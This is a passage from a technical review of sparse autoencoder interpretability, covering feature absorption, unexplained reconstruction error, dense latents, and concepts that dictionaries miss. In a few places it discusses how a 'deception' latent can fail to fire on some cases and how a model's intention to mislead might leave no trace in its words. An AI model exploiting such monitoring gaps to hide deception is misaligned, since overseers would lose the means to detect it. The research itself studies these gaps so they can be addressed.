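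This also limits what researchers can do by editing latents. Chanin and colleagues tried to change the model's answer by switching off the latent for the true letter and switching on the one for another letter. With the best dictionaries this worked well on average, but the edit worked completely on some tokens and not at all on others. Absorption would produce that pattern, because switching off a latent does nothing on a token where it was already not firing.

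### Counting absorptions

One striking case says little about how common the problem is, so Chanin and colleagues defined an absorption rate. For each letter, they:

1. Found the letter's main latents with *k*-sparse probes, allowing for ordinary splits.
2. Collected the tokens that an ordinary linear probe classified correctly but on which every main latent was silent. If there were more than 200, they sampled 200.
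3. Estimated the effect of ablating each latent on those tokens.
4. Counted an absorption if the latent with the largest effect had a cosine similarity above 0.025 with the probe, and if its effect was at least 1.0 larger than the next.

absorption rate = number of absorptions / number of the letter's tokens that the probe classifies correctly

They chose the thresholds by inspecting examples and report that nearby values work about as well, including any value from 0.5 to 3.0 for the lead in step 4. The cosine threshold is so low that a random direction could pass it. It mainly saves computation by discarding latents unrelated to the letter, and the evidence for absorption comes from the ablation.

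The researchers applied the metric to the Gemma Scope SAEs with about 16,000 and 65,000 latents. They also trained L1-penalized SAEs on early layers of Qwen2 0.5B and Llama 3.2 1B, and TopK SAEs on the Llama model. Absorption occurred in every SAE they tested. Among the Gemma Scope SAEs, wider and sparser ones had higher absorption rates. The rate also varied a lot between letters and showed no obvious pattern across layers.

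The letter latents were precise at low L0 but missed many cases. Making the dictionary denser by raising L0 helped them catch more cases, but they also fired on the wrong tokens. The best F1 scores came at an L0 of roughly 25–50 in the first half of the model and 50–100 in the second half, though the best value differed by letter.

The rate is probably an underestimate. It leaves out cases where two or more latents share the absorbed direction, because step 4 requires one latent to stand out. It also leaves out partial absorption, because step 2 requires that the main latents not fire at all.

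The absorption metric stops working after layer 17 of Gemma 2 2B because, around layer 18, attention copies the first-letter information from the word's token to the position where the model gives its answer. In later layers, ablating a latent at the word's token barely affects the answer, whether or not the latent has absorbed anything. Chanin and colleagues expect absorption to continue in these layers, but their method cannot show it. They suggest replacing the ablation with a projection that measures what share of the activation's "starts with S" component comes from each latent. This works at any layer and can include partial absorption, but it does not test whether the model uses the information.

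The absorption metric has also had less scrutiny than some others. *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?* (Chanin, 2026) audited six SAEBench metrics and found two unfit for use, but left out absorption because it diagnoses one specific fault and does not measure overall quality. The audit's artificial data contains 16,384 known features, most of them arranged in trees where a child occurs only with its parent. Researchers could use this data to compare measured absorption with the cases where a parent feature is present but its latent fails to fire.

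### Overlap instead of nesting

In the toy model, every case of the child is also a case of the parent. But *A Geometric View for Understanding Concept Learning and Neuron Interpretation* re-examined absorption in 36 SAEs for Gemma 2 2B and found that almost none of the absorbing latents fired only on tokens that also activated the letter's main latent. About half of their firings were on tokens that do not start with the letter. Most responded to a word or a stem, often along with its translations ("home", "hogar", "hjem"). Each absorbing latent accounted for about 1% of the main latent's misses, and together they accounted for 50–71%.

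The main latent chosen for a letter matched that letter closely in only 5% of cases. The latent for B also fired on "getBean" and "listBox", so the paper describes these latents as detecting a letter near the start of a token. Some apparent misses may therefore come from giving the latent the wrong label, so a missed case is not necessarily an absorbed one. Mislabeling doesn't explain the miss on "short", though, which fits either label. Across the SAEs, the absorption rate was almost uncorrelated with the overall miss rate (0.15) but strongly correlated with the rate of misses that another latent picked up (0.95).

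The paper also found that many holes in TopK dictionaries occur because K other latents score higher than the general latent on the missed token, even though the general latent's encoder score is usually positive there. For these dictionaries, researchers could look for holes in the encoder's scores before the TopK cut, where the general latent is still visible.

### A phase boundary for a different kind of absorption

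Zhang, Yuan and colleagues (2026), in *HiPACE*, derive a formula for when absorption should occur, but they use the word for nearly the opposite effect, in which specific concepts lose their latents. For example, "apple", "banana" and "pear" merge into a single "fruit" direction.

Their model gives each child concept the direction v + αrᵢ. The vector v is the part that all the children share, rᵢ is the part specific to one child, and α sets the size of the specific part. All of these vectors have length 1 and are at right angles to one another. If *k* children are present, the activation is the sum of their directions. The theory then compares two ways of encoding it under an L0 penalty λ:

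- One latent per child gives no error and costs λ*k*.
- A single latent for v costs λ, but loses all the specific parts, for an error of α²*k*.

The single latent is cheaper when λ reaches

λc = α²*k* / (*k* − 1)

With α = 0.5, the boundary is 0.25 × 3/2 = 0.375 when three fruits are present and 0.5 when two are. With one fruit there is no boundary, because the shared latent saves nothing and still leaves an error.

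The formula assumes that several children often occur in the same activation, that their specific parts are equally large, and that the dictionary uses only one of the two strategies. It also ignores the encoder, and most current SAEs use a TopK limit or a threshold instead of an explicit fixed penalty per latent. Zhang and colleagues state that their theorem does not predict the kind of absorption that Chanin and colleagues measure. That kind resembles the other side of the theorem's boundary, where the dictionary has one latent per child, each latent's direction already includes v, and no general latent fires.

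The evidence for the formula is mixed. On artificial data, a direct comparison of the two costs matched it in all 30 settings, but this mostly checks the algebra. Trained TopK SAEs came close in 12 of 16 settings. Zhang and colleagues also preregistered a test on real SAEs for the small model Pythia 160M, based on which latent fired most strongly for each member of a word family. The theory predicted a correlation of −0.6 or lower, and the result was +0.41. They attributed the failure to a bias from family size and developed a new measure based on decoder directions. On held-out word families, it gave correlations of −0.61 and −0.91 at two layers, in the predicted direction. This is encouraging, but they devised the measure after the first one failed and have applied it to only one small model. I would treat the formula as a clear account of one trade-off, but would not use it to predict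 where a real SAE's latents will fail to fire.

### Why the holes stay hidden

Researchers usually label a latent by looking at passages where it fires, which by definition leaves out the absorbed cases. The top examples for latent 6510 are all tokens that start with S, so the label "starts with S" fits every example the researcher sees, and none of them show that the latent fails to fire on "short". The latent's high precision makes the label look even more trustworthy.

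Scoring the label on passages where the latent is silent could reveal cases it misses, but random passages rarely include one. If a concept appears in 1% of passages and its latent misses a fifth of those, the missed cases make up about 0.2% of all passages, so a random sample of 50 silent passages would contain 0.1 of them on average. A researcher would have to search for missed cases deliberately, which requires another way to recognise the concept. Every measurement of absorption described here has one, because the first letter of each token is known beforehand.

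Absorption can therefore mislead an investigator in a way that ordinary splitting does not. Suppose a dictionary has a "deception" latent that does not fire on forged signatures. An investigator who searches the labels for deception will find this latent and have no obvious reason to keep looking, whereas finding nothing might have prompted a further search. The dictionary also has a latent for forgery, but its label may not mention deception, just as the label "short" does not mention S. Someone who used the "deception" latent to detect deception would miss the forgeries, which could be among the more common forms of deception in the data.

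A general latent's failures to fire matter less for discovering concepts because, as Peng and colleagues argue, a latent that misses some cases can still suggest a concept. They matter more for claims that a concept is absent, and for attempts to trace a computation through a few latents, because the general latent fails to fire on some inputs and a different specific latent fires instead on each.

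### How far the first-letter results extend

First letters are convenient to test, but absorption rates measured on them may be too high for many other concepts. Almost every word has a first letter, so a first-letter latent overlaps with thousands of more specific latents, any of which could absorb some of its cases. A latent for a narrower concept has fewer specific latents to lose cases to.

The mechanism requires only that the general direction is present whenever the specific one is, so it isn't limited to spelling. There is evidence that language models represent categories this way. *Incorporating Hierarchical Semantics in Sparse Autoencoder Architectures* (Muchane, Richardson and colleagues, 2025) builds on earlier work which found that a model's vector for "corgi" is the vector for "dog" plus a vector for what distinguishes a corgi from other dogs. In the toy model, "dog" corresponds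 to p and "corgi" to p + c.

Dalili and Mahdavi measured absorption on semantic categories directly. They used ten families of words, including weekdays, countries, colours, languages and animals, and looked at how SAEs for GPT-2 Small represented them in ordinary text. Their main score, mean absorption, estimates how much of a concept's representation comes from latents other than its main ones, so it includes partial absorption. For dictionaries with 24,576 latents, the scores were:

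| Concepts | SAE type | L0 = 60 | L0 = 120 | L0 = 240 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First letters | TopK | 12% | 22% | 23% |
| First letters | BatchTopK | 9% | 25% | 32% |
| Word families | TopK | 49% | 53% | 54% |
| Word families | BatchTopK | 49% | 55% | 66% |

The word families scored at least roughly twice as high as the first letters, so absorption doesn't seem to be specific to spelling. A stricter score, which counts only cases where all the main latents are effectively off, was 30% for word families in the BatchTopK dictionaries with an L0 of 120, compared with 21% for first letters.

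I am cautious about the exact figures. The TopK result at an L0 of 120 had a standard deviation of 18 percentage points across training runs. Some families, such as the weekdays, may also form circles that several latents have to share, and the score could count some of that sharing as absorption.

The mean scores also rise with L0, whereas Chanin and colleagues found more absorption in sparser dictionaries. The two metrics may be measuring different things. In a dense code, more latents are active on each token and each can carry a little of the concept, which raises a score based on shares. The older metric doesn't count this, because it requires the main latents to be silent and a single other latent to dominate in their place. "A Geometric View for Understanding Concept Learning and Neuron Interpretation" supports the older trend for cases where the general latent doesn't fire at all.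 As L0 grew, the general latent went from firing on 41% of a specific latent's firings to 99%. The same paper found that latents for weekdays often fell outside the latent for "time", which suggests that semantic hierarchies break up in a similar way to letters.

Unlike deception, weekdays and countries can be identified from a list of words. Even recent work on hierarchies has kept to easily labelled concepts, and Cao and colleagues still use first letters to measure absorption. Abstract concepts also have looser hierarchies, in which a specific case doesn't always involve the general concept. For example, a sentence about a forged signature may come from a fraudster or from a forensic handbook, so the model may represent deception in only some of these cases. The toy model with exceptions suggests that the general latent would then fire more weakly rather than not at all. In a TopK or JumpReLU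 dictionary, though, a weak score can fall below the cutoff, and the latent would again fail to fire.

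## What is in the part that the dictionary cannot rebuild?

In the toy model of absorption, reconstruction is perfect because the child latent supplies what the parent latent leaves out. But real dictionaries fail to rebuild part of almost every activation. Researchers call this unexplained variance "dark matter". Wider dictionaries leave less of it, but each increase in width helps less.

### Error that remains as dictionaries grow

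Gao and colleagues fitted a formula to the errors of their TopK SAEs for GPT-4. With *n* latents in total and *k* firing on each token, it is

FVU = exp(−0.50 + 0.26 ln *k* − 0.017 ln *n* − 0.042 ln *k* ln *n*) + exp(−1.32 − 0.085 ln *k*)

Only the first term contains *n*. For *k* = 32 the formula gives:

| Latents | Term that shrinks with width | Constant term | FVU |
|---|---|---|---|
| 131,000 | 0.22 | 0.20 | 0.42 |
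| 16.8 million | 0.10 | 0.20 | 0.30 |
| 1 billion | 0.05 | 0.20 | 0.25 |

The last row extrapolates far beyond any dictionary they trained. Halving the first term takes about 70 times as many latents. Letting more latents fire lowers the constant only a little, to 0.18 for *k* = 128.

Gao and colleagues were initially unsure why the formula should include a constant, but adding one made it fit much better. They suggest the constant may come from unstructured noise in the activations, which a dictionary can hardly compress. They tested this by training SAEs on random Gaussian vectors. According to the survey *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (2026), doubling the width reduced the error on those vectors by about 3%, compared with about 16% on GPT-2 activations. An error that falls this slowly would look constant over any practical range of widths.

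The constant can't be a true floor for TopK SAEs, because an infinitely wide one could have no error. It applies to the sizes people can train, which are the ones that matter to an investigator.

### Predicting the error from the activation

In *Decomposing The Dark Matter of Sparse Autoencoders*, Engels, Smith and Tegmark (2024) tested whether the error is more than noise by trying to predict it from the activation. They used 329 public SAEs for Gemma 2 2B, Gemma 2 9B and Llama 3.1 8B. They ran the models on 300 passages and dropped the first 200 tokens of each, because SAEs reconstruct early tokens unusually well. Then they fitted linear regressions on 150,000 activations and scored them on another 97,000 using R², the share of the target's variance that the prediction accounts for.

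They first predicted the squared length of the error, a single number per token. R² was mostly between 0.70 and 0.95, but it was low in the first few layers and dropped again in the last few. Simpler predictors, such as the identity of the token, the length of the activation or the number of latents firing, generally did much worse.

Missing features would produce this result. Suppose a dictionary lacks two features with perpendicular unit directions a and b, which always occur with strengths 2 and 3. When one or both occur, the error is 2a, 3b or 2a + 3b, and its squared length is 4, 9 or 13. If the other features are perpendicular to both, the dot product of the activation with the vector 2a + 3b equals the squared length in each case. Real features vary in strength and overlap slightly, so the prediction would be good but imperfect.

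Predicting the whole error vector was harder. R² ranged from 0.15 to 0.72 and fell as dictionaries got wider or L0 rose. The worked example in the first section shows what a high R² could mean. The SAE there left out d₃, so the error was the part of the activation along d₃. If it did this on every token, the error would be a fixed linear function of the activation and R² would be 1. If it left out d₃ on some tokens and d₂ on others, no single linear function could reproduce the error.

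Shrinkage could also make the error predictable, but it does not appear to be the whole explanation. An SAE that returned 90% of every activation *x* would leave an error of 0.1*x*, which is trivially linear in *x*. Gemma Scope reconstructions are about 10% shorter than the originals. If shrinkage alone made the error predictable, though, the predicted error would point in the same direction as the activation, with a cosine similarity near 1, and Engels and colleagues measured about 0.5.

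They summarise the result loosely as about half of the error vector being linearly predictable. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* notes that they averaged R² over coordinates without weighting by variance, so the average may differ from the share of the total error that the regression predicts.

### Linear and nonlinear error

The regression splits the error in two. If *B* is the fitted matrix, then

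linear error = *Bx*

nonlinear error = (*x* − *x̂*) − *Bx*

nonlinear FVU = 1 − R²(*x*, *x̂* + *Bx*)

The last line measures what remains unexplained after adding the predicted error back to the reconstruction. If an SAE has an FVU of 0.30 and the regression accounts for half of its error, the nonlinear FVU is 0.15.

In the two middle layers with the most SAEs (layer 12 of Gemma 2 2B and layer 20 of Gemma 2 9B), the nonlinear FVU stayed almost constant as width grew at a fixed L0, so widening the dictionary reduced only the linear part. In four other layers the nonlinear FVU fell somewhat with width, but those layers had too few SAEs to be sure. Letting more latents fire also reduced the nonlinear FVU.

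For layer 20, Engels and colleagues fitted total FVU with a power law plus a constant of 0.186. The curve gives 0.31 for 16,000 latents and 0.22 for a million. The constant is higher than the nonlinear FVU, so if both trends continued, some linear error would remain at any width.

Larger dictionaries also fail on the same tokens as smaller ones. Engels and colleagues compared pairs of SAEs for layer 20 and found that multiplying the smaller SAE's squared error on each token by a single fixed number predicted the larger SAE's errors well, though less well the more the two differed in size. On a sample of 100 tokens, the linear error shrank as the SAEs got wider, while the nonlinear error on each token stayed mostly the same. Widening a dictionary that reconstructs a passage badly should therefore improve that reconstruction only modestly.

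To explain these patterns, Engels and colleagues propose that the error has three ingredients:

- features that the SAE has not learned
- a dense component of the activation that no small set of directions can capture
- mistakes that the SAE introduces itself, for example by firing a latent at the wrong strength

They suggest that the linear error consists mostly of the first two and the nonlinear error mostly of the third. If so, much of the nonlinear error contains no concepts to discover, because it does not come from the model.

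To test this, they used an SAE's reconstructions in place of real activations, so that the true features were known. They hid some of the latents and added noise either to the activation or to the SAE's output. The regression method attributed the noise to the right source, with correlations of 0.98 and 0.90. It did not work properly when they built the activations from random directions instead. The explanation is therefore plausible if a model's features are arranged much like SAE latents, which is uncertain.

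### What the two parts contain

Engels and colleagues next took a dictionary for Gemma 2 9B whose linear and nonlinear errors were about equal in size and trained a new SAE on each type of error. If the linear error consisted largely of missed features, a second dictionary should find them. The SAE trained on linear error reached an FVU of about 0.54, compared with 0.59 for the one trained on nonlinear error. A language model given descriptions of the latents also predicted when they fired about five percentage points more accurately for the SAE trained on linear error.

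Both differences favour the proposed explanation, but they are small. Each new SAE left more than half of its target unexplained, far more than SAEs of this size leave unexplained in ordinary activations. The linear error therefore does not consist only of sparse features that a second dictionary could learn. The interpretability scores add little evidence, because SAEs trained on randomised models can also score well.

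The linear and nonlinear parts of the error matter about equally to the model's predictions. When Engels and colleagues added one part back to the reconstruction, the model recovered performance roughly in proportion to that part's size, with perhaps slightly more for the linear error. Even if the SAE itself causes most of the nonlinear error, that error still damages the output.

The best evidence that the linear error contains missed concepts is indirect. *Resurrecting the Salmon* (2025) trained SAEs on about 50 million tokens of medical questions and answers and compared them with Gemma Scope. The medical SAEs explained 15–20% more variance, and their error was less linearly predictable. Some of their latents responded to infectious mononucleosis or to the catalase test for identifying bacteria, while examples from Gemma Scope on similar text included latents for "often" and "get".

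One would expect this if the general dictionaries' linear error contained medical features. However, a specialist dictionary has an obvious advantage on its own subject, and the comparison did not show that any particular concept was in the general dictionaries' error. The nonlinear FVU was also higher for the medical SAEs, so specialising did not remove the nonlinear error.

The error clearly has structure, but none of these experiments shows that it contains concepts a person could name. A regression can predict a dense signal spread over hundreds of directions as easily as a missing latent. Stronger evidence would come from isolating a direction in the error, describing it, testing the description on inputs that almost fit it, and confirming that the reconstruction lacks the same information. An activation decoder could suggest candidate descriptions.

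### Two attempts to reduce the error

Some of the error may come from the encoder, which quickly estimates which latents should fire. Engels and colleagues kept the dictionary fixed and replaced the encoder with gradient pursuit, a slower search for a good combination of the same number of latents. Total FVU fell by 3–5%, but the nonlinear FVU barely changed. They suspect that the search mostly corrected easy linear errors such as shrinkage.

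They also tried to predict the layer-20 SAE's error from other SAEs' reconstructions of the layer-19 stream and of the attention and MLP outputs added to it. These reconstructions might contain what the layer-20 SAE missed. They predicted 4–14% of the variance in the nonlinear error and 6–10% in the total error. The layer-20 reconstruction itself predicted 50% of the nonlinear error, but that figure is hard to interpret because the definition of nonlinear error already includes the reconstruction.

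The second method may help people who trace computations through the model, since it links some of the error to latents they can already inspect. For someone searching a single layer, at least 90% of the error remains.

### Are the errors pathological?

An error of a given size can do more or less harm depending on its direction. Gurnee (2024), in *SAE reconstruction errors are (empirically) pathological*, replaced activations in GPT-2 Small with their SAE reconstructions. He measured the change in the model's next-token probabilities using KL divergence, which is zero when two probability distributions are identical and grows as they differ more. For comparison, he also replaced each activation with a random point as far from it as its reconstruction was.

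The reconstructions changed the output 2.2 to 4.5 times as much as the random points did. For SAEs trained on attention outputs instead of the residual stream, the ratio was only 0.9 to 1.7. Shrinkage did not explain why the reconstructions had a larger effect than the random points. Errors compounding across tokens did not explain it either, because the ratio for the affected token stayed above 2 when Gurnee replaced just one activation. Many reconstructions were about as harmful as a typical random error, but many others were far worse.

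Gurnee took this as a sign that SAEs make systematic errors, so lowering reconstruction error might not make them more faithful. A commenter on the post interpreted the result more favourably, arguing that a small random vector has little effect on the model's output because it is nearly perpendicular to every direction that later layers use. An SAE that has learned roughly the right directions will make its errors along those directions, so its errors affect the output more. Gurnee thought the argument made sense, but replied that if it were right, the gap should be more consistent than the data showed.

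The random points were also an unfair comparison, because real activations vary much more in some directions than in others, and a uniformly random direction doesn't reflect this. In *Investigating Sensitive Directions in GPT-2*, Lee and Heimersheim (2024) instead used the difference between two other real activations, scaled to the same length as the SAE's error. They also tried the difference between two artificial activations with the same mean and covariance as real ones. An earlier study had moved each activation towards another one, but this also subtracts part of the original activation, which has a large effect of its own.

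With these new baselines, most of the gap went away. At layer 6, the SAE errors and the artificial differences had nearly the same effect. The results still varied considerably between layers, so Engels and colleagues overstate the result when they write that the effect disappears.

If activations are sums of features, the difference between two activations is a mixture of features. An SAE's error therefore seems to disturb the model about as much as an equally large mixture of real features would. That removes most of the reason to think SAEs have a special defect. It also means that the error is considerably more harmful than random noise of the same size, so a low FVU can understate the harm.

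GPT-2's output hardly changes when a real activation moves a short distance, so each real activation sits on a kind of plateau. In *Evaluating Synthetic Activations composed of SAE Latents in GPT-2*, Giglemiani, Petrova and colleagues (2024) built artificial activations by summing SAE latents, matching some of the latents' statistics and geometry. These sums lacked the characteristic plateaus, so they were missing something that real activations have.

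### What an optimal dictionary can leave out

The theory that explained why hierarchies split also predicts which features can remain in the error. Dorrell considers an idealised dictionary with an L1 penalty and asks when no small change to it would lower the loss. Let u be the direction of a missing feature, *s* its strength minus its average strength, and σ² its variance. For every latent with direction d,

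−cos(d, u) must lie between (λ/σ²) × min *s* and (λ/σ²) × max *s*

where the minimum and maximum cover only the tokens on which that latent is off. In Dorrell's loss, λ is half the weight of the L1 penalty.

For example, a missing feature that occurs on 10% of tokens with a strength of 10λ has an average strength of λ, so *s* is 9λ when the feature is present and −λ when it is absent, and σ² is 9λ². If the feature occurs independently of the latent, both values appear while the latent is off. The condition then allows any cosine between −1 and 0.11, so the feature can stay in the error unless its direction is noticeably similar to the latent's. Within that range, the latent would have to fire on new tokens to pick up the feature, and the penalty for doing so outweighs the improvement in reconstruction.

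Now suppose that the missing feature is "labrador" and the latent is "dog". There are no labradors while "dog" is off, so *s* is always −λ there and the allowed range shrinks to a single value, a cosine of exactly 0.11. At any other cosine, the "dog" latent can lower the loss by adjusting its strength on labrador tokens, since it already fires on all of them. The dictionary therefore adds part of the labrador direction to "dog".

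According to this theory, an optimal dictionary's error contains features that occur fairly independently of the ones it has learned. A special case of a known concept gets mixed into an existing latent, but an unrelated concept can be left out entirely. The omitted concept is harder to discover because no existing latent gives an investigator a reason to look for it.

Dorrell also shows that extra latents stop helping once no activation's error vector is longer than λ. With an L1 penalty, some error can therefore remain at any width, even if the activations contain no noise. This doesn't explain Gao and colleagues' constant, because TopK SAEs have no such penalty. The conditions are necessary but not sufficient for a dictionary to be optimal. When Dorrell took SAEs trained on web text and tested them on other datasets, the clearest violations of the conditions were in computer code, among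 whitespace latents that had tracked formatting in the training data.

### Signals present on most tokens

A sparse code is badly suited to signals the model represents almost all the time, because a latent for such a signal uses part of the sparsity budget on nearly every token. These signals are natural candidates for the dense component that Engels and colleagues propose. However, dictionaries do capture some of them, in latents that fire far more often than expected in a sparse code.

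Sun, Stolfo and colleagues (2025), in *Dense SAE Latents Are Features, Not Bugs*, studied latents that fire on more than 10% of tokens, which many researchers had suspected were training artefacts. When they removed the subspace spanned by these dense latents from the activations of Gemma 2 2B and trained a new SAE on what was left, it learned far fewer dense latents. Removing a subspace spanned by the same number of non-dense latents did not have this effect, so the dense latents respond to something in the activations.

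Many of these latents come in pairs with nearly opposite directions. A latent's coefficient can't be negative, so an SAE needs two latents to represent a quantity that varies both above and below a typical value. Dorrell derives the same result for one-dimensional data, where the best dictionary uses one latent if the variable is active less than half the time and an opposite pair otherwise.

Sun and colleagues identified several kinds of dense latent, including these:

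| Kind | What it tracks | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Position | Distance from the start of the sentence, paragraph or text | Rank correlation with that distance above 0.4 in size |
| Nullspace | How uncertain the model is about the next token | Ablating some of them shifts that uncertainty much more than ablating random latents |
| Alphabet | The first letter of tokens to promote or suppress | 91–99% of the 100 most affected tokens share the letter |
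| Context-binding | Whichever topic is current in the passage | Steering brings up that passage's topics |

Context-binding latents are hard to label as concepts. One pair in layer 12 seemed to separate facts about a casino from the search for its buyer in one passage, and healthcare from a press conference in another. Sun and colleagues steered the model along such directions and asked a second language model to judge which side of the pair each continuation resembled. The judge found 2–5% of cases unclear when given examples from the same passage, and 53–80% when the examples came from other passages. They don't rule out a general meaning that people find hard to describe, but a fixed label would miss how these directions behave.

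So at least some dense signals are real, and the model uses them. Neither paper shows that these signals make up the dense part of the error. Engels and colleagues suggest giving SAEs a small dense channel alongside the sparse latents, which would be one way to test whether they do.

### How much is missing?

The size of the error depends heavily on what researchers count. Delisle and Tan (2026), in *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders*, trained TopK SAEs on ten language models in which a single direction accounts for 70–99.9% of the variance. It comes from a few coordinates that take extremely large values, often on the first token. SAEs rebuild this direction almost perfectly, which makes the overall score look excellent. If *w* is the direction's share of the variance, then

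FVU outside the direction ≈ reported FVU / (1 − *w*)

For Qwen 2.5 7B, their SAEs explained 99.96% of the variance overall but left 33% of the variance outside the dominant direction unexplained. Across the models they compared, this unexplained share ranged from 12% to 33%. The problem is milder in Gemma Scope 2, a newer public collection, where the error outside the direction is about 2.1 times the reported error. Dropping the first token removes most of the effect in Llama 3.1 8B but hardly any in Qwen, so Engels and colleagues probably protected at least their Llama results by dropping 200 tokens.

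The dominant direction also distorts the ranking of latents by importance. In each model, 38 to 106 latents jointly rebuild it, and their other components cancel out. Ablating one of these latents breaks the cancellation and harms the model, so Delisle and Tan found them near the top of the ranking in the most affected models. In GPT-2, 47 of the 50 most important latents had no match in a second training run, so anyone who started with the most important latents there would mostly be studying latents that depend on the random seed.

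A direction's variance is also a poor guide to how much it affects the model's output. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* describes a dictionary that used 593 latents for the direction with the highest variance, although changing that direction had no effect on the output after the first token. In another experiment, researchers isolated a component of concept vectors that held 6–7% of their variance. Swapping this component between two concepts put the second concept among the model's top five answers in 59% of trials, compared with 5% when they swapped the rest of the vectors.

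Noroozi, Puranik and Madhow (2026), in *Shaped SAEs*, found a similar imbalance in Gemma 2 2B, where a small number of directions account for most of an activation's average effect on the final layer. A small reconstruction error along those directions could therefore matter more than a large error along others.

Explained variance also doesn't measure how many concepts a dictionary recovers. *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* tested four SAE designs on artificial data with known features. Three of them recovered only 7–9% of the true features while explaining about 71% of the variance. A dictionary can miss rare concepts with especially little effect on the score. Suppose a feature appears on one token in 10,000 and its squared length is a tenth of the activations' total variance. It contributes about 0.001% of that variance, so a dictionary could miss a thousand such features and lose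 only about one percentage point of FVE.

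## Which concepts do dictionaries miss?

Explained variance barely changes when a dictionary misses a concept, so researchers have to check for missing concepts one at a time. Some concepts have no latent of their own, but several other latents together preserve them in the reconstruction. Reading the latents' labels won't reveal these concepts. In other cases the reconstruction loses the information, and no method that relies on the dictionary can recover it.

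A dictionary may miss a concept because the concept is rare in the SAE's training text, extends over many tokens or many directions, or does not lie along a single line in activation space. A larger dictionary and more text should help with rare concepts but may do little for the others.

### Rare concepts

Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Monosemanticity*, trained SAEs with about 1 million, 4 million and 34 million latents on the middle layer of Claude 3 Sonnet, then Anthropic's mid-sized model. To find out whether a dictionary had a latent for a concept, they:

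1. Gave the model a short text ending in the concept, such as "The physicist Richard Feynman".
2. Took the five latents that fired most strongly on the last token.
3. Asked Claude to describe what each of these latents responds to.
4. Had a person judge whether any description singled out the concept.

A latent for mid-20th-century physicists would count as a latent for Feynman only if it responded especially to him, and even then only barely. Claude could name every London borough and dozens of streets in many of them, but only about 60% of the boroughs had a latent in the largest dictionary.

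The researchers then took 100–200 concepts from each of four categories (chemical elements, cities, animals and foods) and counted how often each name appeared in text similar to the SAEs' training data. Common elements almost always had a latent and rare ones usually did not. The threshold was similar in all four categories. A concept had an even chance of a latent when its frequency was slightly below 1 divided by the number of live latents, which works out roughly as follows:

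| Latents | Share dead | Live latents | Even chance of a latent at about one mention per |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 million | 2% | 1.0 million | 1 million tokens |
| 4 million | 35% | 2.7 million | 2.7 million tokens |
| 34 million | 65% | 12 million | 12 million tokens |

The largest dictionary has 32 times as many latents as the smallest, but the rarest concepts it captures are only about a dozen times rarer, because so many of its latents are dead. By the same rule, a dictionary would need around a billion live latents to capture a concept that occurs once in a billion tokens. It would also need more training text if an SAE needs a fixed number of examples to learn a concept.

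The 60% figure may be a little low, because the test ignored latents outside the top five. The reconstruction may also still include the other boroughs. Templeton and colleagues point out that a latent for large non-capital cities and another for places in New York state would together specify New York City. But an investigator reading the labels would have to work out the combination.

Their SAEs and the language model had similar training data, so they could not tell whether the SAE's data or the model's mattered. Later work suggests that the SAE's data matters by itself. The medical SAEs described earlier learned latents for specialist terms when researchers changed the SAE's training text but kept the same language model. Lamsiyah and colleagues report a more extreme result on artificial data, using a training method that aims latents at particular firing frequencies. The method recovered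 all 128 features when those frequencies covered the true ones, but only 3.9%, or about five, when they did not.

Rarity is a particular concern for anything a model learns late in training. Researchers usually train SAEs on general text, where a behavior learned in chat training may hardly appear.

### Meaning that lasts longer than a token

The SAE loss treats every token separately. *Priors in Time* (Lubana, Rager et al., 2025) shows that this implicitly assumes that the latents active on one token are independent of those on the next, and that the number of latents needed stays about the same throughout a passage. Neither assumption fits the paper's measurements. The number of dimensions the activations occupy grew steadily through a passage, and the preceding 500 tokens could account for up to 80% of an activation's variance.

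An SAE can still learn a latent that stays on for a whole paragraph despite these assumptions. Some of the dense latents described earlier, such as those for position, track signals that change slowly. But the loss has no term that encourages consistency from token to token.

Lubana and colleagues compared ordinary SAEs with a method of their own, Temporal Feature Analysis. It first predicts as much of each activation as it can from earlier tokens, then gives the remainder a sparse code. They trained both on activations from Gemma 2 2B and split the activations over a passage into a slowly changing half and a quickly changing half. The table gives the similarity between each code and each half, on a scale from 0 to 1:

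| Code | Slow half | Fast half |
|---|---|---|
| ReLU SAE | 0.37 | 0.54 |
| TopK SAE | 0.35 | 0.54 |
| BatchTopK SAE | 0.35 | 0.54 |
| Temporal method, predictable part | 0.75 | 0.18 |
| Temporal method, new part | 0.19 | 0.75 |

In 50 artificial stories with clear breaks between events, tokens from the same event had similar predictable codes but rather different SAE codes. Clustering a story's SAE codes mostly grouped repeated words, such as the occurrences of "and". Other tests used sentences that invite a wrong first reading, such as "The old man the boat", where "man" is the verb. Clustering the SAE codes tended to give the wrong reading, while the predictable codes linked the words correctly.

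These comparisons are good evidence that word-level detail dominates SAE codes. They are weaker evidence that SAEs have no latents for events or topics, because they use the whole code. One latent could stay active throughout an event and hardly affect the similarity between two tokens' codes if dozens of word-level latents changed between them. The predictable part also has an advantage in these comparisons because the method constructs it from the context.

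A more direct test is to train an SAE with a loss that does reward consistency and see what it learns. *Temporal Sparse Autoencoders* (Bhalla, Oesterling et al., 2025) set aside 20% of the latents for high-level meaning and added a loss term that pushes them to fire similarly on neighbouring tokens and differently on tokens from other texts. The researchers then used exam questions to test how well a probe on the latents could identify a token's part of speech, the question it came from, and that question's subject.

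The temporal SAE clearly outperformed two standard designs on subject and question, and roughly matched them on part of speech. Its FVE in Gemma 2 2B was 0.75, compared with 0.75 and 0.76 for the others. So the activations contained this information in a form that a dictionary could use, but ordinary training had organised it badly. The training term's contrast with other texts was important, since replacing the term in a smaller model with a plain penalty for differences between neighbouring tokens lowered probe accuracy by 7 percentage points for subject and 10 for question.

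In a small test of discovery, the researchers behind the same paper compared the average latents of preferred and rejected replies in a public dataset of human preferences. The temporal SAE returned expected topics, such as violence and crime, along with puzzling ones like "quotes and speech". The researchers investigated the puzzling ones and found that rejected replies tended to be longer, because raters had often preferred a short irrelevant answer to a long harmful one. One of the standard designs returned latents for bicycle components and ecosystem dynamics, which led to no similar finding.

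Subject matter is probably the easiest kind of lasting meaning to find, since the words of a passage usually reveal it. A model's intention to mislead might last as long without any words that reveal it, or it might matter only for a single phrase, in which case a reward for consistency would not help find it.

### Circles and other shapes

*Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear* (2024) reports that GPT-2 and Mistral 7B represent the days of the week and the months as circles. It also finds that Mistral 7B and Llama 3 8B use such circles for calendar arithmetic, such as finding the day two days after Monday. The researchers found the circles with the help of SAEs, so the dictionaries had not lost them, although no single latent represented a whole circle.

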